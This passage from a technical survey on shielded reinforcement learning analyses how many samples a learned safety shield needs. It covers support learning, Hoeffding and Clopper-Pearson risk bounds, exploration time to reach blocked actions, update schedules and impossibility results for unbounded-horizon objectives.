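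This is enough to compute the maximally permissive shield for absolute safety, which the paper calls the most general safe scheduler. The learner needs the probabilities only to keep penalties low. It learns them for each task rather than for each pair, so one finished job gives it information about every state in which that task appears.

Their Lemma 2 proves that the safe region of such a system is always a single end component. The scheduler cannot influence when jobs arrive, and from any safe state, the arrivals may return the system to its initial state, in which all tasks submit a new job at the same moment. A safe action is always available along the way. The scheduler therefore never enters an island, and if it picks at random among the safe actions, it visits every safe state infinitely often with probability 1.

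But the scheduler learns a job's running time only if the job finishes before its deadline, and a soft job may not get enough processor time. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues call the safe region good for sampling if, for every soft task, there is a safe state in which a new job arrives and some safe schedule is certain to finish it. They prove that under this condition the scheduler can learn all the distributions to any chosen accuracy and confidence without ever missing a hard deadline. It chooses safe actions at random until it reaches one of these states, then finishes the job and repeats the process.

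In their example, a hard job arrives every four ticks, takes two ticks and must finish within two, so it has to run immediately. A soft job arrives every three ticks, takes one or two ticks, and must also finish within two. The pattern repeats every twelve ticks:

| Soft job arrives at tick | Ticks before its deadline | Ticks free of hard jobs | Certain to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 1 | none | no |
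| 3 | 3 and 4 | 3 | no |
| 6 | 6 and 7 | 6 and 7 | yes |
| 9 | 9 and 10 | 10 | no |

One soft job in four is certain to finish, so the system is good for sampling. It fails a stronger condition that Busatto-Gaston and colleagues call good for efficient sampling. Under that condition, the scheduler can always reach, within a limited number of steps, a state from which it can meet every later deadline of the hard tasks and of the soft task in question. When the condition holds, the total learning time is polynomial in the size of the task system. In a small test system that met the condition, with one hard and two soft tasks, the best penalty rate computed from the learned model quickly converged to the true rate, about 0.06.

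The stronger condition is sufficient but not necessary for fast learning. In the twelve-tick example, a usable job arrives in every cycle. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,200 finished jobs, or 14,400 ticks, are enough to estimate the two running-time probabilities to within 0.05 with 0.99 confidence.

If the hard job in the example arrived every three ticks, every soft job would arrive together with a hard one and get no processor time before its deadline. The scheduler could then never learn how long the soft jobs take, even if it kept visiting every safe state forever.

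## How fast the learned shield approaches its limit

Convergence speed depends on how many visits each pair needs before the shield decides correctly about it, and on how long the learner takes to make them. If a simulator can start in any pair, as in the pipeline of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, every sample can be a needed visit, so 187 visits to each of the grid's 12 pairs take 2,244 samples. An online learner has to travel to each pair, so its time depends mostly on how often it reaches the needed pair that it visits least.

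### Visits for absolute safety

Suppose a learner takes the support of a pair to be the next states it has seen so far. It is wrong only until it has seen every possible next state. Each further visit to every pair multiplies the earlier bound on the chance of this error by 1 − p_min. With p_min = 0.05, every 45 visits to each pair divide the bound by ten. For 1,000 pairs, it falls from 0.01 after 283 visits to each pair to 0.0001 after 373.

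A support is either complete or incomplete, so the shield reaches its target abruptly rather than gradually. It can allow a dangerous action for a long time until a single observation corrects it. If the learner keeps visiting every state-action pair, every possible next state appears after finitely many visits with probability 1. Once they all have, the shield equals the true-model shield. This holds even if the learner doesn't know p_min. However, the learner needs p_min to tell when the supports are complete, and a pessimistic shield can't certify anything without that information.

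### Visits for a risk threshold

For probabilistic safety, the number of visits depends on the lookahead h and the margin m, which is the distance between a pair's true risk and the threshold.

Suppose the true and learned distributions of each pair differ by at most η in total variation. By the same coupling argument as in the bound on lost return, the model error shifts a policy's risk over h steps by at most hη. The shield decides correctly as long as

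hη ≤ m

If a pair has two possible next states, the total variation distance is simply the error in the probability of one of them. Suppose that the observed frequency equals the true probability. The worst model in a Hoeffding interval is then one half-width away, so the half-width must shrink to m/h. By the formula for Hoeffding intervals, this takes

n = ln(2/τ) · h² / (2m²)

visits, where τ is the accepted chance of error for the interval. Halving the margin or doubling the lookahead makes the number four times as large. The table shows it for τ = 0.001.

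| Margin | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2,376 | 238,000 | 24 million |
| 0.02 | 9,502 | 950,000 | 95 million |
| 0.01 | 38,005 | 3.8 million | 380 million |

The observed frequency is rarely exactly right. If it is off by one half-width in the unfavourable direction, the worst model is two half-widths from the truth, and every number in the table quadruples.

For a fixed margin m, the chance of a wrong decision still falls geometrically. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that an observed frequency errs by more than m/h after n visits is at most 2 · exp(−2nm²/h²). With a margin of 0.04, dividing this bound by ten takes 720 visits for one step (h = 1) and 7.2 million for 100 steps (h = 100), compared with 45 visits for the support. A shield with a positive margin on every pair therefore also becomes exactly right after finitely many visits, but this can take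 far longer than learning the support.

### Why shields become usable sooner

In Brorholt and colleagues' experiments with a 100-step lookahead, most shields became usable after one or two updates, or 1,000 to 2,000 episodes. An agent that visited a pair once per episode would need 24,000 updates to reach 24 million visits.

Part of the gap arises because a shield counts as usable here as long as it rarely needed its fallback. One certified action in each state the agent often visits is enough to meet that standard, even if the shield is wrong about all the other actions.

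The bound also adds an error for every step, although many steps have no uncertainty that matters. In the grid with θ = 0.05, the move up from b1 has a margin of 0.04 and unlimited lookahead, so the bound would require infinitely many visits. But the agent faces the wind only until it returns to the bottom row, where it can stay safe with certainty. If it moves down whenever it can, it gets there after 1.1 uncertain steps on average. Replacing h with 1.1 gives about 2,900 visits. The exact calculation with τ = 0.001 gives only 249 visits each to (a1, down) and (a2, down), because the wind has to strike twice to do harm.

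Errors do add up if the agent repeats the same risky action. If an action has a 0.0001 chance of failure and the agent takes it 100 times, the total risk is about 0.01. To keep the total within 0.05, the chance per step may be at most 0.00051. Establishing this with Hoeffding intervals would take about 22 million visits, which is close to the bound.

A Clopper-Pearson interval needs far fewer visits, because rare failures vary much less than the worst case that Hoeffding's inequality covers. After 30,000 visits with three failures, the interval's upper end is about 0.00046. The total risk is then at most 0.045, and the shield certifies the action. If the total risk stays at 0.01 while the lookahead h grows, the number of visits needed in this example grows in proportion to h rather than h².

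The default intervals of Brorholt and colleagues are even narrower after many visits. With a prior that covers almost the whole range and carries the weight of ten observations, the upper end exceeds the observed frequency by at most 10/(10 + n) after n visits. Setting this equal to m/h gives 240 visits for one step and about 25,000 for 100 steps, again with a margin of 0.04. These intervals shrink faster, but they have no stated confidence level.

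The two exceptions in the experiments, the PAC estimator and the aircraft environment, fit this explanation. The PAC estimator uses Hoeffding intervals. An aircraft episode lasts 20 steps, so the first 1,000 episodes supply only about 12 visits per state on average. Brorholt and colleagues don't report the margins of the pairs, so their results cannot confirm or refute the dependence on m.

### A margin of zero

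As the margin shrinks to zero, the number of visits grows without limit. For a pair whose margin is zero, such as (a2, down) in the grid with θ = 0.1, a pessimistic learner's behavior depends on its intervals.

With intervals that are valid for all sample sizes at once, the shield keeps blocking the pair, but its data never rule out that it will certify the pair later. At any moment, the data would fit a true risk slightly below 0.1 just as well, and the shield would eventually certify a pair with that risk.

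If the learner instead recomputes an interval meant for a fixed number of samples, the shield's decision never stops changing. Kueffner and colleagues show that such intervals fail using the law of the iterated logarithm. It implies that, with probability 1, the gap between the observed frequency and the true probability exceeds any fixed multiple of 1/√n infinitely often, in both directions. A Hoeffding half-width is such a multiple, so the upper end of the interval drops below 0.1 and rises above it again infinitely often, and each time the shield allows the move and then forbids it.

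For Hoeffding intervals, this is hardly a practical concern. With τ = 0.001, the typical size of the largest swings reaches the half-width only when the number of visits has more than 600 million digits. With the default intervals of Brorholt and colleagues, the reversals would be easy to observe. As calculated earlier, after 10,000 visits the upper end of such an interval for a wind probability of 0.1 is too low in about 39% of cases. The shield allows the move in those cases and blocks it in the others.

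### Time to reach a blocked pair

An agent that explores at random takes a particular blocked action with probability ε/|A| each time it is in the right state, where ε is the exploration rate and |A| the number of actions. Suppose a pair lies behind k blocked actions in a row, and the environment's transitions lead the right way with probability r in total. One attempt then succeeds with probability

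q = r · (ε/|A|)ᵏ

The chance that E attempts all fail is (1 − q)ᴱ, which is at most exp(−qE), so ln(1/δ)/q attempts are enough to reach the pair with probability at least 1 − δ. The table assumes one attempt per episode, four actions, the default exploration rate of 0.05 and transitions that always go the right way.

| Blocked actions in a row | Episodes on average | Episodes for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
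| 1 | 80 | 240 |
| 2 | 6,400 | 19,000 |
| 3 | 512,000 | 1.5 million |
| 4 | 41 million | 123 million |

With one attempt per episode, the agent would have about a 2% chance of completing a sequence of three even once in 10,000 episodes. If it passed the start of the sequence 100 times per episode, the chance would be about 86%. Collecting 187 visits at one attempt per episode would take about 96 million episodes on average, so gathering the data can take much longer than one would expect from the visit counts.

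The fallback can shorten the sequence. If the learner has no data on the top row of the grid, the agent needs a random step only to get there, because the fallback then allows it to move down. A random step takes the agent up on one visit in 40 from b1, where it has two actions, and on one visit in 60 from b2, where it has three. An agent that moves back and forth between these two cells, and always moves down from the top row, needs about 22,000 steps to collect 187 visits each to (a1, down) and (a2, down).

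A higher exploration rate makes long sequences much more likely. With ε = 0.2, a sequence of three occurs once in 8,000 attempts instead of once in 512,000. But the agent then ignores the shield's restrictions on a fifth of its steps.

Directed exploration avoids this problem by planning a route to pairs with little data. If transitions are reliable, it can reach the pair behind three blocked actions in every episode, so 187 visits take 187 episodes. It can also prevent violations elsewhere. An agent that explores randomly with ε = 0.05 needs 512,000 episodes on average to complete the sequence once. At 100 steps per episode, it makes about 2.6 million random draws in that time, and many of them may be dangerous. Directed exploration does not change the risk of each visit to the pair itself.

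Planning a route to a state does not make rare outcomes there more frequent. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies agents that do not always observe their reward. It uses a directed exploration method that adds a bonus for rarely visited state-action pairs, and it bounds the number of samples the method needs. When the chance of observing the reward is low enough, that chance dominates the bound. A shield learner faces the same limit if the outcome it needs to see is rare, because it must still take the action many times after reaching the state.

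These methods also assume that the agent is allowed to go wherever its plan leads. A compliant learner with a pessimistic shield is not, so better planning can save it time only among the pairs the shield already allows. Brorholt and colleagues did not test directed exploration, so their experiments do not measure how much time it would save.

### How often to recompute the shield

New data change the agent's options only when the learner recomputes the shield. This can slow convergence if pairs have to be certified in sequence, each giving access to the data for the next. Ten such stages need at least ten updates, which take at least 10,000 episodes if the learner updates the shield every 1,000 episodes, however quickly the data arrive.

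More frequent updates also widen the confidence intervals if the learner has to divide its accepted chance of error among the updates. Suppose the total chance is 0.001 and the i-th update gets a share proportional to 1/i². After 102,400 visits with an update every 100 visits, the Hoeffding half-width is 0.0104. If the learner instead updates after 100, 200, 400 visits and so on, it has made only 11 updates by then, and the half-width is 0.0079. With an update every 100 visits, it would need about 80% more visits to reach 0.0079.

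The longer gaps between updates also cause delays. If the data become sufficient just after the update at 51,200 visits, the learner can't use them until the next update, at 102,400. Kueffner and colleagues show that the best confidence sequences are valid after every visit, and that their width still shrinks at the same rate as with the doubling schedule, in proportion to √(ln ln n / n) for large n. With simple shares and a check after every visit, the width shrinks more slowly, in proportion to √(ln n / n).

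A learner with such a sequence can update as often as computing power allows without widening its intervals. Frequent updates may still slow convergence by restricting the agent too early, as they seem to have done in antlion and gravity.

### When there is no limit on the horizon

The numbers given so far for probabilistic safety all assume a limited lookahead or an outcome that is soon settled. Without either, no fixed number of samples is enough for every environment. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves this for objectives in linear temporal logic (LTL), a standard language for requirements on sequences of events.

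The argument uses two MDPs in which the agent starts in a state g and must never reach a state q. In the first, action 1 leads to a harmless state h with probability p, and action 2 leads to q with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays in g. The second MDP swaps the two actions. In either MDP, the agent is safe forever if it always takes the action that can lead to h, but it eventually reaches q with probability 1 if it always takes the other.

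Until the learner has seen a transition out of g, its data look the same in both MDPs. Whatever it does, it then has at most an even chance of choosing well in one of them. The probability that N samples contain no such transition is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. To keep the chance of a bad policy at or below δ in both MDPs, the learner therefore needs at least

N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.1, this is 1,609 samples if p is 0.001 and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The learner doesn't know p, so it cannot fix a sufficient number in advance. A simulator doesn't help either, because the bound also holds for a learner that can sample any pair at will.

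Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every LTL objective that cannot be decided within a fixed number of steps. They show in Theorem 1 that an objective has a general finite-sample guarantee if and only if it can be decided in this way. Such a guarantee therefore exists for "do not reach q within 100 steps" but not for "never reach q".

A guarantee for a shield with limited lookahead can therefore hold in all environments with a given number of states and actions. The lookahead must still be long enough to cover the danger, as the crossroads results showed.

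Knowing the graph would solve the original example, because the learner would see which action can lead to q. But suppose both actions can lead to both h and q. When the agent leaves g, one action takes it to h nine times out of ten, and the other takes it to q nine times out of ten. The graph is now the same in both MDPs, so the learner must again wait for transitions out of g. It still can't know in advance how long this will take, but it can tell from its intervals when it has seen enough. The methods of Kueffner and colleagues provide this kind of guarantee. The learner stops once it has enough data, and its answer is then correct at the stated confidence.

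Knowing the minimum transition probability lets us bound the number of samples in advance. Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, study the related task of proving from samples that a given policy reaches a target with probability 1. Their proof assigns each state a number that must fall by some fixed amount on average at every step until the agent reaches the target. One such number is the expected number of steps to the target, which falls by exactly 1 on average at each step.

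Without further knowledge, this task is impossible with a sample size that depends only on the number of states and actions and the accepted chance of error. If the learner knows p_min, the expected time to the target is at most

D / p_minᴰ

where D is the greatest distance, in steps, from any state to the target along the shortest possible path. The reasoning is the same as for the earlier hitting-time formula, with D in place of the number of states. For the grid policy that keeps making trips up from b1, with the pit as the target, D is 5 if the agent always moves left from b2 and b3. The bound is then 500,000 steps, compared with 6 million from the earlier formula and an actual average of 219 from b1.

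The number of samples in Akshay and colleagues' theorem is polynomial in D / (p_min/2)ᴰ, among other quantities. For p_min = 0.1, this expression is 16 million if D is 5 and about 10¹⁴ if D is 10. It is not known whether a better method could avoid the exponential growth in D.

Experiments by Akshay and colleagues suggest that the condition behind this bound is too strict. A proof computed from a learned model is guaranteed to hold in the true model if the model error times the longest expected time to the target is below 1. This condition failed in three of seven test MDPs, but the proof was valid in all seven. In the largest MDP, with 100 states, the product was about 107 because one rare transition made the expected time very long. The number the proof assigns to each state still fell by at least 0.958 per step on average. Akshay and colleagues created each true model by slightly changing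 the learned one, so they tested the condition but not how many samples a learner needs.

Yang and colleagues list other ways to restore a guarantee. One is to give the learner the time the MDP takes to settle into a steady state, but Kueffner and colleagues object that computing this time is as hard as solving the original problem. Another is to drop the requirement of a fixed accuracy and report the best interval found, which in the worst case runs from 0 to 1.

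Another option is to replace the objective with a similar one that is easier to learn, such as a version that approaches the original as a parameter approaches its limit. Yang and colleagues conjecture that these versions are learnable at any fixed value of the parameter. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) notes that one such translation is faithful only past a threshold that depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so no fixed value can be certified in advance.

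A learner that knows none of these quantities can still converge, but it cannot tell when it has. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) propose a staged method for objectives where the agent must reach a target. In stage k, the learner assumes that the minimum transition probability is 1/2ᵏ, runs enough simulations to bring both the accuracy and the chance of error to 1/2ᵏ under that assumption, and computes a policy. Eventually the assumed minimum falls below the true one, and the guarantee for that stage becomes valid.

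The accuracy also eventually becomes finer than the smallest difference in value between an optimal and a suboptimal policy, which plays the same role as a shield's margin. From then on, any policy within the required accuracy must be optimal. If the true minimum is 0.05 and the difference is 0.001, this happens at stage 10. The chances of error from stage 10 onwards add up to about 0.002, so with probability at least 0.998, every policy from then on is optimal. But the learner doesn't know the minimum or the difference, so it can't tell that it has reached stage 10.

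Palasamudram and colleagues use a simulator, where a bad policy in an early stage does no harm. A shield that learned supports in the same way would start by assuming minimum probabilities that are too high, so it could certify dangerous actions. In stage 2, for example, it would assume a minimum of 0.25 and accept a 0.25 chance of error. For a single pair, the formula for complete supports requires only 10 visits, which would miss a dangerous transition with probability 0.05 about 60% of the time. By stage 5, the assumed minimum is low enough and the formula requires 219 visits, but by then an agent in the real environment may already have taken the dangerous action many times.
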